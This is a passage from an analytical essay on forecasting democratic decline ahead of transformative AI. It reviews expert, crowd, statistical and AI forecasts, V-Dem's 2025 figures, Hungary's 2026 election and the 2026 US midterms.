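| Share of cases with a change | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did very well. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists.

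Specialists forecast border changes no better than non-specialists, and the advantage over base rates had become small by the 25-year mark. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear proliferation was better than the science behind border changes. Engineers know what a country needs to build a bomb, but nobody has an equally reliable account of what makes a province break away.

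The fate of a democracy looks more like the second type of question. It depends on courts, parties, soldiers and voters, and no sign reveals a would-be autocrat the way enriched uranium reveals a nuclear program. But both groups still beat the base rate in their 25-year forecasts about borders. So moderately useful long-range forecasts of which countries will be democracies seem possible, though this is an inference from a different subject.

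The study is also small, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey and time horizon as separate cases, although many share the same event. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, for instance, settled three of them. Tetlock and colleagues chose to ask about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. The forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute, and could not choose any probability between 0% and 10%.

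The study's nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war over ten years at 5%, while the non-specialists put it at 13%. None happened, so the specialists scored better. In one of the study's thought experiments, a nuclear war breaks out between 1997 and 2007, and the specialists' Brier score on the nuclear war questions becomes 0.85, worse than the non-specialists' 0.73. Someone who dismisses a rare disaster will nearly always look like the better forecaster until it happens. A good record on ordinary political questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right to dismiss the collapse of a rich democracy.

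### Forecasts about American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth and other universities, has surveyed experts about democracy in the United States since 2017. In several surveys it asked for the probability of particular events, nearly all of them bad, such as a disputed election leading to violence that killed more than ten people. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* (Little 2024) compared these forecasts with what happened. The experts gave the 69 clearly negative events with known outcomes an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them occurred. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events occurred.

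The experts' individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20. Little compares this with the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. Always answering 22% would have scored 0.17, better than the typical expert, but nobody knew beforehand that 22% of the events would happen.

The group as a whole knew much more than its average member. Little grouped the events by their median forecast and checked how often those in each group occurred. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, one occurred, the indictment of Hunter Biden in 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 occurred. About 15 of the 69 events occurred overall, so roughly one of the 13 with medians from 50% to 75% did. As a group, the experts ranked the events well, but an event with a median forecast of about 60% probably would not happen.

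This kind of error is easy to correct. Little fitted a curve that converts the experts' median forecast into the rate at which such events had happened. It lowers a median of 70% to 41% and a median of 50% to 14%. The Good Judgment Project's formula would have raised the same 70% to 78%. The right adjustment evidently depends on the group and the questions, so a correction that improves one set of forecasts can make another worse.

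| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, uncorrected | 0.20 |
| Median of all experts, uncorrected | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts, corrected | 0.10 |

The 0.10 probably overstates the curve's accuracy. Little does not describe testing the curve on events he left out when fitting it, and a flexible curve can match one-off quirks of the 69 events. The events are also related, since many depended on how a few people behaved after the same elections.

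Among the experts, specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, though they still overstated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. The experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. This matters for the dispute over whether expert ratings exaggerate the decline of democracy, because some of the same kinds of people produce those ratings.

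### Did the correction survive Trump's second term?

Little also applied his curve to nine forecasts from November 2024, just after Donald Trump won his second term. They are a better test than the original 69 because he published the corrected numbers before anyone knew the outcomes.

One of them concerned the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules and can hinder a majority that wants to pass more legislation by simple majority vote. The experts' median forecast gave a 50% chance that she would lose her job by June 30, 2025, and the correction lowered this to 14%. She kept her job, so the uncorrected forecast scored 0.25 and the corrected one 0.02.

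This result favors the correction, but only weakly, because the event would also have failed to happen half the time if 50% had been right. Someone who thought beforehand that the two forecasts were equally likely to be right should now be about 63% confident in the corrected one.

Other forecasts on the list are less helpful for judging whether it was wise to correct the experts' forecasts. The experts were nearly certain that the administration would have the Justice Department suspend at least one prosecution related to the 2020 election or the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Trump ordered the department to drop the pending January 6 cases on his first day in office, but Little's curve barely changes forecasts that are already close to 100%.

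Another forecast was that the administration would direct the Justice Department to investigate Joe Biden "or another leading Democrat". It has prosecuted Letitia James, the Democratic attorney general of New York, but whether she counts as a leading Democrat is a matter of judgement. The forecast that Trump will try to stay in power after January 2029 cannot be settled for years.

The best test of the correction could be the forecast that Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend which to remove, because the correction cut its probability from 70% to 41%. If he creates the board before leaving office, the uncorrected forecast will score 0.09 and the corrected one 0.35. If he does not, they will score 0.49 and 0.17.

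There is also some indirect evidence that forecasts remained too gloomy. The experts' average rating of American democracy (on a scale from 0 to 100) fell to 53 in April 2025. It was back at 60 in the first ratings collected for the following winter's survey, higher than earlier forecasts had predicted, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026).

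The group still corrects its experts' forecasts for pessimism. The correction is fitted to data from 2020 to 2024, so it is reliable only if the next few years resemble those. If a president starts doing things that earlier presidents only threatened to do, the correction will lower pessimistic forecasts that have become accurate.

No correction exists yet for the experts' longer forecasts, which are the most relevant to a transition in the early 2030s. In July 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2032 the United States would have unfair elections with weak checks on its leaders, or something worse, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). They also expected their rating of American democracy, then 60, to be 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement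 wins. At most one of these three conditional forecasts can be scored, because only one of those candidates can win.

### The Democracy Threat Index

In December 2025, Bright Line Watch joined the forecasting site Metaculus to launch the U.S. Democracy Threat Index. Metaculus (2025) describes it as the average probability of 39 events that would be bad for democracy, such as a federal court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. Forecasters give separate probabilities for 2025–26 and 2027–28, and the most accurate ones share $10,000 in prizes.

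*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the index's expected level for 2027–28 peaked at 47% around the end of November 2025, began falling in mid-December, and settled at 39%. The post suggests the fall may have followed smooth off-year elections and a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James.

By August 11, 2026, 11 of the 37 events that remained in the 2025–26 set had happened, four of them before the index began. Of the other 33, seven (21%) had happened, with more than four months to go. This is close to the 22% in Little's sample, although the events are different and the final rate may be higher. Forecasters thought none of the events that had not yet happened was more likely than not to happen by the end of the year. They gave the highest probability, 45%, to an announcement that the Justice Department was investigating or prosecuting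 one of the opposition's most senior figures.

For 2027–28, forecasters mostly expected more of the same. They gave a 95% chance that the president would grant pardons or commutations to at least ten people linked to him, and an 85% chance that the White House would direct agencies against three or more prominent critics. Every event they put at 75% or higher had already happened in 2025–26, so a forecaster could have rated all of them likely just by assuming that past events would recur.

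The overall number is harder to interpret than the answers to the individual questions because it is a simple average. A ten-point rise in the chance that a president suspends habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) would add about a quarter of a point, and so would a ten-point rise in the chance that several Senate or governor candidates skip their debates.

Critics have also attacked the choice of events. One commenter on Metaculus's announcement accused Bright Line Watch of listing things it expected from the Trump administration and leaving out questions that might embarrass Democrats. Metaculus replied that the group had also criticised the Biden administration harshly. The Astral Codex Ten post makes a milder version of the objection. The organisers wrote the questions in 2025, around that year's worries, and then looked up how many of the events had happened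 under Biden, which could make his years look better than they were. This bias matters much less when the index is used to track what forecasters expect to happen next, because the questions stay the same while the probabilities change.

### Statistical models and the problem of rare events

Experts and volunteers can follow only a few countries closely, but a statistical model can produce a forecast for every country every year. This makes such models attractive to governments that want early warnings.

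The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the US government, built the best-known model of this kind. It used a few facts about each country, such as its regime type and infant mortality rate, to identify about two years ahead which were at risk of civil war or a serious collapse of democratic institutions. It classified roughly 80% of past cases correctly.

That sounds more useful than it is. Suppose that a crisis begins in 2% of countries in a given year, and that a model raises an alarm for 80% of the countries that will have one (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 80% of those that will not (its specificity). In 1,000 cases, where each case is one country in one year, the results would be:

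| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No crisis | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the model's 212 alarms, or about 7.5%, come before a crisis. A model that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of cases, compared with 80% for this one, but it would be useless because it would miss every crisis.

The real model is still useful, because an alarm raises the estimated risk from 2% to 7.5% and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%. An aid agency choosing among 200 countries could sensibly concentrate its spending on the ones with alarms. The model is much less useful for judging whether one particular country will be a democracy when it builds transformative AI, because even after an alarm the predicted event probably won't happen. For half the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 98.4%.

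V-Dem's forecasts of adverse regime transitions, which estimate the chance that a country will drop to a lower regime type within two years, face the same difficulty. They also rely on regime types with unclear boundaries, and the changes that are easiest to predict near those boundaries may be the least important.

More data and better methods may make forecasts more accurate. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, trained small neural networks on V-Dem data from 113 countries. A linear model assumes that a given rise in income, for example, has the same effect everywhere, but these networks let the effect vary. They also use eight years of a country's history, while most models use one or two. On data not used in training, their errors were about 10% smaller than those of the best linear model.

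That is a modest gain for a much more complicated method, and the model predicts gradual movement in measures of democracy, not whether a particular government is about to fall. The results offer a possible explanation for the long argument over modernization theory. Income had no direct link to democracy in the linear model, while in the flexible one it improved prediction, but the direction of the link changed with a country's level of development, which averaging over all countries would hide. Coppedge and colleagues caution that a variable can improve a forecast without causing the outcome.

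### Turchin's forecast

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, predicted that political instability in the United States and Europe would rise sharply around 2020. This forecast is the most celebrated success of a theory-based model. In his theory, stagnant wages and growing inequality come with "elite overproduction", in which a society produces more ambitious, educated people than it has high positions for. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead popular discontent. He pointed to falling trust in government and rising public debt as further signs.

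The timing of Turchin's forecast of a spike in instability was impressive, since 2020 brought large protests and January 2021 brought the attack on the Capitol. Yet the forecast has several of the faults that Muehlhauser found in older predictions. What counts as a spike is somewhat open to interpretation, and Turchin gave no probability, so the forecast cannot be given a Brier score.

The success is stronger evidence for the theory if the unrest was unlikely anyway. Suppose that unrest on that scale around 2020 had a 20% chance of happening if the theory was wrong, and was certain if it was right. Someone who in 2010 gave the theory a 5% chance of being right should have raised this to about 21% afterwards. That is a big increase from one forecast, but the theory would still be more likely wrong than right.

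The forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025) agree with Turchin that Trump's presidency and the rise of populist parties in Europe were seriously destabilising. But they mention a different explanation for populism, the end of fast post-war growth in the 1970s and 1980s, which does not involve surplus elites.

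Zeng and colleagues' own model leads them to a different forecast, that a spending crisis in China is more likely than a political collapse in America. They expect governments to struggle as populations age, because fewer workers will have to pay for more pensions and health care. The problem is worst in China, where the working-age share of the population is projected to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with at most about four points in the United States. These population projections are fairly dependable, since most of the workers of 2045 are already alive. The link between an ageing population and political trouble is much less dependable, and it would be weaker still if AI took over much of the work and governments could tax the proceeds.

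### AI forecasters

AI systems now do well against people in forecasting competitions. Bright Line Watch compared three of them, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting tournament, Preseen came third and Mantic ninth among more than 1,200 human and AI entrants. In the summer cup, as of August 19, Mantic was fifth among more than 500 entrants, and the other two were sixth and eighth.

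Their forecasts for the Threat Index show their strengths and weaknesses. The table gives the probabilities for six questions about 2025–26 on which at least one AI disagreed sharply with the Metaculus forecasters.

| Event | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader enters politics | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Happened |
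| Firm gets a $100m benefit after a $1m payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Happened |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
| Justice Department goes after a top opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| Government alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| Official tells police not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

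In the first two rows, Preseen and FutureSearch did well because they identified events that had already happened and met the questions' criteria, not because they predicted them. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had registered as a candidate for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. The prison company GEO Group had received a government contract worth over $100 million after giving $1 million to a political group linked to Trump. The human forecasters and Mantic missed that these events counted.

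In the other four rows, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities because they thought existing evidence might already meet the criteria, but Bright Line Watch found it insufficient. If none of the four happens by the end of 2026, the average Brier scores on the six questions will be 0.21 for Mantic, 0.32 for both Metaculus and FutureSearch, and 0.38 for Preseen. The six questions are among those with the biggest disagreements, so these scores cannot rank the forecasters in general. They do show that an AI can read far more news than a person and still lose that advantage by misreading the criteria.

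The AIs and the human forecasters agreed much more on the questions for 2027–28, where nobody can confuse past events with future ones. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI was 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025–26. The 2027–28 correlation fell to 0.65 for events that had not yet happened in Trump's second term, so part of the agreement came from the easy assumption that recent events would recur.

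Some of the remaining disagreements are about the events that would matter most. Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–28, while the three AIs gave 11% to 17%. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 66% chance that the president's net worth would reach at least four times what it was before he took office, compared with 14% to 31% from the AIs. Some disagreements were about which historical period to use. An AI will forecast far fewer prosecutions of political opponents if it takes its base rate from the decades after Watergate than if it uses 2025–26.

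The AIs also make reasoning mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Bright Line Watch asked for the likely results of certain events, assuming those events had occurred, and FutureSearch failed to apply that assumption in one of its explanations. This error is worrying for anyone who wants to forecast the transition with AI, since most useful questions about it are conditional, such as what a government would do if one of its companies automated AI research.

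Each competition lasts only a few months, so these systems have no record at the horizons Tetlock tested. Their developers cannot easily create one by asking them the questions from 1997, because the training data contain the answers.

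## Whether democracy is in lasting decline

Alyssa Vance's *The Dictatorship Problem* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, is one of the few political forecasts that look ten years ahead and name an outcome anyone can check. Vance argued that the most likely outcome was for most democratic Western countries to become fascist dictatorships over the next decade. About a third of that decade has passed.

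### A forecast of Western dictatorship

Vance defined fascism as a system without meaningful elections, in which a nationalist, populist and socially conservative state persecutes its opponents and minorities. She relied mainly on trends. Three well-known sets of ratings, from V-Dem, the American nonprofit Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), all showed democracy declining around the world. Far-right parties were growing even in Spain and Portugal, which had seemed immune to them. She expected such parties to win fair elections and then end democracy by backsliding. She argued that populists rarely lose elections once in power, and that in most countries many voters like the idea of a strong leader who ignores parliament.

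Readers replied that her own trends implied a much milder decline. One extended them for another ten years and got five fewer "free" countries and seven more "non-free" ones, out of 195. The EIU's world average would fall from 5.3 to 5.0 or 5.1 on a ten-point scale. Another reader noted that Western Europe had lost only 0.08 points on that scale in a decade. Even if the decline became ten times as fast, the region would still be more democratic than Mexico or Peru.

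Extrapolating past trends can't rule out a sudden collapse, but someone who predicts one needs a reason to expect it. For half of a group of democracies to fail within ten years, each would need about a 6.7% risk of failing per year. That is nearly four times the rate Diamond found for all the world's democracies in 2009–19, including poor and new ones. Vance's best answer was that political movements now spread across borders through the internet, so many democracies could fail together. This makes a wave of failures more plausible without making it likely.

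The most useful argument in the comments was about hybrid regimes, which hold elections but tilt them heavily in the government's favour. Vance claimed that these usually turn into full dictatorships "rather than being voted out". One reader suspected that she had forgotten the rulers who lost, and checked the countries the EIU had listed as hybrid in 2012. A fair share had become authoritarian by 2022, and only three (Singapore, Sri Lanka and Albania) had become flawed democracies. Other readers defended Turkish elections as real contests. Before the May 2023 vote, betting markets gave President Erdoğan only a 30% to 35% chance of winning, and his opponent got 48%. They also pointed out that Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, had not gone to prison despite his conviction for insulting officials. Turkish authorities jailed him in March 2025 on other charges.

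Vance's main forecast is doing badly so far. For it to come true, more than half of the countries in Western Europe and North America would have to become dictatorships by 2033. At the end of 2025, this was still the only region in which Nord and colleagues classed every country as a democracy.

Her predictions about the United States have been much more accurate. She thought the Republicans would probably regain power in 2024, and that Trump would replace officials with people loyal to him. According to Nord and colleagues, his administration has since removed people it considered disloyal from the upper levels of the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the FBI, and dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. In February 2026 a reader who had been unsure about the post in 2023 added a note that Vance had been "more correct than not". This is a fair judgement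 of her chapter on America, but too generous to the forecast as a whole.

### V-Dem's figures for 2025

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies worldwide. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic, and only 18 are becoming more democratic. The size of the measured decline in democracy depends on whether the average gives every country the same weight.

| How V-Dem weights countries | Level of democracy in 2025 | Fall from the peak |
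|---|---|---|
| Equally | Same as in 1995 | 10% since 2012 |
| By population | Same as in 1978 | 30% since 2003 |
| By size of economy | Lowest in over 50 years | 36% since 2000 |

The decline is much steeper in the lower rows because it has affected large countries such as India and the United States. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population, since democracy is about people. The size of the economy is probably the best of the three weights for judging who will govern during the transition, because only rich or very large countries are likely to build transformative AI first.

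Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, argues in a separate article that the present wave of autocratization is longer, wider and deeper than the one in the 1930s. This comparison describes the number and size of the declines but gives little indication of how much democracy is left. The world still has more than twice as many democracies as in 1975.

The wave may also have peaked. V-Dem recorded 50 autocratizing countries in 2021 and 44 in 2025. Nord and colleagues warn against reading much into this drop, partly because V-Dem may still revise the recent counts upwards. Turnover is also high, with ten of the 44 countries new to the list, including Italy and the United Kingdom.

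The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in a single year. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy, though it is close enough to the boundary that it may still belong in the higher category.

| Part of the index | Before the decline | 2025 |
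|---|---|---|
| Limits on the president from Congress | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Limits on the president from the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Viktor Orbán took more than four years to cause a decline this large in Hungary. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger decline in one year. Five of those declines followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of extra powers.

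The comparison with coups calls for some caution, since a coup usually ends elections and that did not happen in the United States. Nord and colleagues report that the electoral parts of the American score held steady. But V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 score reuses their judgement of the 2024 election and does not cover any election held under Trump's second administration.

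Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor subjects. On his first day he pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. Nobody disputes these events, but people disagree about how much they should lower the US score on a 0-to-1 scale of democracy.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng used indicators that require less judgement than expert ratings, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders get around term limits. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news about threats to democracy. They acknowledged that leaders might instead be weakening democracy in subtler ways that only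 a knowledgeable observer would notice, but thought that existing evidence did not establish this.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of them from V-Dem, replied that the supposedly objective indicators cover only a small part of democracy and also depend on judgement. They found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time.

Election results are a slow way to detect democratic decline. After Orbán returned to power in 2010, he won three elections in a row. A government with an even chance in each fair contest would do that one time in eight, and popular governments would do it more often. After 12 years, someone who looked only at who won would have had weak grounds for suspicion, even though Hungary had by then been an autocracy for four years, according to V-Dem.

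V-Dem's equally weighted world average has fallen by about 0.04 since 2012. If experts everywhere had become stricter by just 0.003 points a year, that would explain the whole fall. The same shift could not plausibly explain the fall of 0.45 in Hungary, or most of the fall of 0.22 in the United States. Little and Meng's objection is therefore strong against the claim that the typical country is becoming less democratic, but much weaker against the claim that several large and important countries are.

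V-Dem's experts have sharply raised their ratings of some countries, including Poland and Mauritius after changes of government. General gloom among experts should lower nearly every score, so these increases are good evidence against a uniform bias. They don't rule out a more selective one, such as a tendency to rate countries lower when academics dislike their leaders. The experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy have also made poor forecasts about it.

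Freedom House and the EIU agree with V-Dem that democracy is declining. Freedom House recorded its nineteenth consecutive year of global decline in 2024, when 60 countries declined and 34 improved. The EIU's world average fell to 5.17 that year, already most of the way to the level that Vance's reader had extrapolated for 2033. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three organisations rely heavily on the judgement of people who read much of the same news and so could share a mistake. The Freedom House and EIU figures also predate Trump's second term, so they can't confirm the large fall V-Dem reports for the United States.

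In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), Nils Weidmann, Mats Faulborn and David García had two language models answer V-Dem's questions about countries to see whether they would be more neutral than human experts. The models agreed with the experts in many cases. Where they disagreed with the experts, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other consistently too generous. Averaging the two helped, but a researcher can't know beforehand which way a new model will lean. Models also learn from news reports and probably from V-Dem's own publications, so even perfect agreement would not have settled whether the experts are right.

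### Hungary after sixteen years

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took office in 2010 with two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution without other parties' votes. Over the following years, according to Nord and colleagues, the government removed checks on its own power, interfered with elections and severely restricted the press. V-Dem has classed the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Hungary has fallen further on the Liberal Democracy Index than any other country on the current list.

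Hungary is also hard for modernization theory to explain, because its income in 2018 was well above the level at which Przeworski and Limongi had found that democracies stop failing. If V-Dem's classification is right, their threshold no longer holds, even inside the European Union.

On April 12, 2026, Orbán lost the election after 16 years in power. Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won a two-thirds majority. Orbán had rewritten the electoral law to give the largest party extra seats, and in 2026 those seats went to Tisza.

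Governments sometimes lose elections in countries that V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies, as happened in the Gambia in 2016, Zambia in 2021 and Mauritius in 2024. Unfair rules and a captured press give a government a large advantage, but it can still lose if it is unpopular enough. The government's defeat in Hungary shows that the votes counted, but it doesn't show that the opposition had a fair chance in earlier elections or that the country had been a democracy all along.

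These four defeats are also counterexamples to Vance's view of hybrid regimes, because they show that a ruler can lose power instead of becoming a dictator, even after many years. She may still be right about what usually happens, since rulers in Belarus, Nicaragua and elsewhere did become dictators.

Tisza has the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, the electoral law and the rules for appointing judges. A narrow victory would have left much of Orbán's system in place, because he had protected many of his changes with laws that only two-thirds of parliament can alter. Reducing Fidesz's influence over public offices and the media will take longer, since its appointees hold posts with long terms and business owners friendly to the party bought up much of the private media. A government that forces such people out quickly may have to use some of the methods it condemned. V-Dem's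 published scores stop at the end of 2025, so they do not yet reflect anything the new government has restored.

Poland's experience suggests how quickly democracy in Hungary might recover. The nationalist Law and Justice party governed Poland for eight years before losing power in 2023. Donald Tusk's coalition immediately began restoring freedom of expression and the independence of state institutions. Nord and colleagues find that Poland has recovered much of what it had lost, but two years after the change of government it was still less democratic than in 2015. Tusk lacked the votes to override vetoes by presidents allied with his opponents. Magyar should find vetoes less of an obstacle, but Orbán governed for twice as long as Law and Justice, so Magyar has more to undo.

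In 2025 MacAskill listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had entrenched their power. This was reasonable at the time, but Orbán's defeat a year later counts against it. His control over the media and the courts grew for 16 years, but he never reached lock-in escape velocity, because he could still lose power at every election.

The case is weaker evidence about a ruler with advanced AI. Orbán needed millions of people to vote for him, and ordinary police and officials to accept the result. He also governed a small country that depended on European money, some of which the EU withheld over rule-of-law concerns. The government of a superpower would face much less outside pressure.

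Orbán's sixteen years in power were also more than three times as long as a five-year transition would be. Hungarians have recovered the ability to change their government, but if transformative AI had arrived in 2020, Orbán would have decided how the Hungarian state used it.

### How often declines reverse

Political scientists call a period of autocratization a "U-turn" if it gives way to democratization within about five years. In *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and four colleagues identified 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023. About 52% of all periods of autocratization ended in a U-turn, and over the last 30 years the share was 73%. In 90% of U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

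These numbers differ from Boese and colleagues' finding that only about a fifth of democracies that start to autocratize avoid breakdown, because the two studies measure different things. A democracy that breaks down and then returns, as Bolivia's did after its annulled election of 2019, counts as a breakdown in one study and a recovery in the other. The 73% also includes countries that were already autocracies, became harsher, and then returned to their earlier level of autocracy.

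V-Dem's latest data contain ten U-turns that are still in progress.

| What happened to democracy | Countries |
|---|---|
| It declined but never broke down | Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho, Poland |
| It broke down and came back | Bolivia, Mauritius, Zambia |
| It broke down and has not come back | Benin |
| The country was an autocracy throughout | Thailand |

Zambia's recovery has already failed. The opposition won the 2021 election and the country was a democracy again by 2022, but the new government then began its own attacks on the media and other freedoms. V-Dem moved Zambia back to electoral autocracy in 2025, though it is only just below the threshold for democracy.

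In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argue that most of the recent recoveries have been short-lived. Nord's team measured whether a country regained its earlier level of democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues asked whether it stayed there. Both can be right if countries often recover and then decline again.

The changes in V-Dem's list over a single year support the gloomier view. Three of the ten U-turns on the previous year's list, in Ecuador, the Maldives and Tunisia, have ended with new declines. Including Zambia's, four of the ten went wrong. One year is a small sample, and the Maldives is still far more democratic than before its recovery. But if recoveries failed at close to that rate every year, few would last a decade.

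Nord and colleagues report that 28 of the 44 countries still autocratizing were democracies when their declines began, and that democracy has broken down in 15 of these, or 54%. This is only a rough estimate of the chance that a declining democracy will fail. It is too high because countries that recovered have left the list, but it may also be too low, since eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years and may yet fail.

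Half of the 28 had become more democratic shortly before the decline began, and ten of those 14 have broken down. Of the other 14, whose politics had been fairly stable, five have broken down: Hungary, India, Mexico, the Philippines and Serbia. The difference fits Treisman's view that experience of democracy protects a country, but the protection is not complete. India is among the five, though it had held competitive elections for most of the time since independence.

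Most recoveries have started with an election that the government lost, as in Brazil in 2022, Poland and Guatemala in 2023, Botswana and Mauritius in 2024, and now Hungary. So the best sign that a decline can still be reversed may be that the people in power can lose an election and would leave if they did.

### The American midterms of 2026

The United States had its first national test of this kind in the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won both chambers. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including seats in Texas and South Carolina and one in Kansas that the party had not won since 1932, according to Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) and International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). By the next day they had at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. In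 the House they had 228 seats, ten more than they needed for a majority, with 68 races still undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026).

The losers' reaction was at least as important. Trump, who had refused to accept his own defeat in 2020, said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", International Business Times reported. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, one of the most prominent Republicans to lose, conceded.

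A defeat on this scale is strong evidence that nobody rigged the national result in the government's favour, but weaker evidence that the rest of the process was fair. Hungary's election shows that an opposition can win by a landslide even when conditions favour the government, and intimidation or unfair rules in particular places could have affected close races without changing who controls Congress. V-Dem's experts will judge separately whether officials ran the election independently, whether the government intimidated its opponents and whether there were voting irregularities. States still have to certify the results, and the new members do not take their seats until January.

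The result does contradict part of Vance's argument. In 2023 she wrote that the electoral maps for both chambers were biased enough to let Republicans win them with a minority of the vote. That may have been true in a close year, but the bias was not enough to prevent Republican losses in a bad year. The result also fits her critics' view that US elections remain real contests, even if the president has much more power between them than he used to.

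A new majority in Congress could reverse the largest single fall in the American score. Between 2023 and 2025, V-Dem's rating of how well Congress oversees the executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4 out of 4. Nord and colleagues interpret the lower rating to mean that Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate even illegal acts by the executive. From January, Democrats will be able to investigate the administration and reject its appointees. In the Associated Press poll, about seven in ten voters said Congress was not doing enough to check the president, which gives Democrats a reason to use these powers.

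They will not be able to do much more than that without Trump's agreement. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and they are far from having that in the Senate. Trump can keep governing by executive order, and the courts will still have to decide many of the resulting disputes. The midterms therefore don't amount to a U-turn. In Brazil and Poland the recovery began when the head of government changed, and Americans cannot elect a new president until 2028. Bright Line Watch's experts expect a great deal to depend on who wins that election.

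If AI takes over AI research during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the same president will still be in office, but he will face a Congress with the power and the motive to ask what his administration is doing with AI.

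## Whether climate and economic stress lead to authoritarian rule

About 74 of the world's 87 democracies are not currently autocratizing, by V-Dem's count. Many people worry that climate damage and economic hardship will cause more of them to start before transformative AI arrives. For that to happen in a particular country, it has to come under severe stress, and enough people have to respond by wanting a leader who ignores the usual limits on power. Such a leader then has to win office and ignore those limits, and the courts, the legislature and the voters have to fail to stop them.

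Researchers have mostly studied one or two of these steps at a time. A study can show that hard times increase votes for extreme parties without showing that those parties ever gain enough power to damage democracy.

### Financial crises and the far right

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) provides the best long-run evidence on how voters react to hard times. It covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, and compares politics before and after systemic banking crises. Its figures for extreme parties start in 1919.

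Far-right parties together won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after it. A more careful estimate, which allows for growth and inflation, is a rise of about 30% of their earlier vote, which would take them from 6% to about 8%. The far left made no comparable gain.

The pattern also appears outside the Great Depression and the crash of 2008. After Norway's banking crisis of 1987, the populist Progress Party rose from 3.7% of the vote to 13%. But some of the largest jumps followed the 2008 crash. The True Finns, for example, rose from 4.1% in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011.

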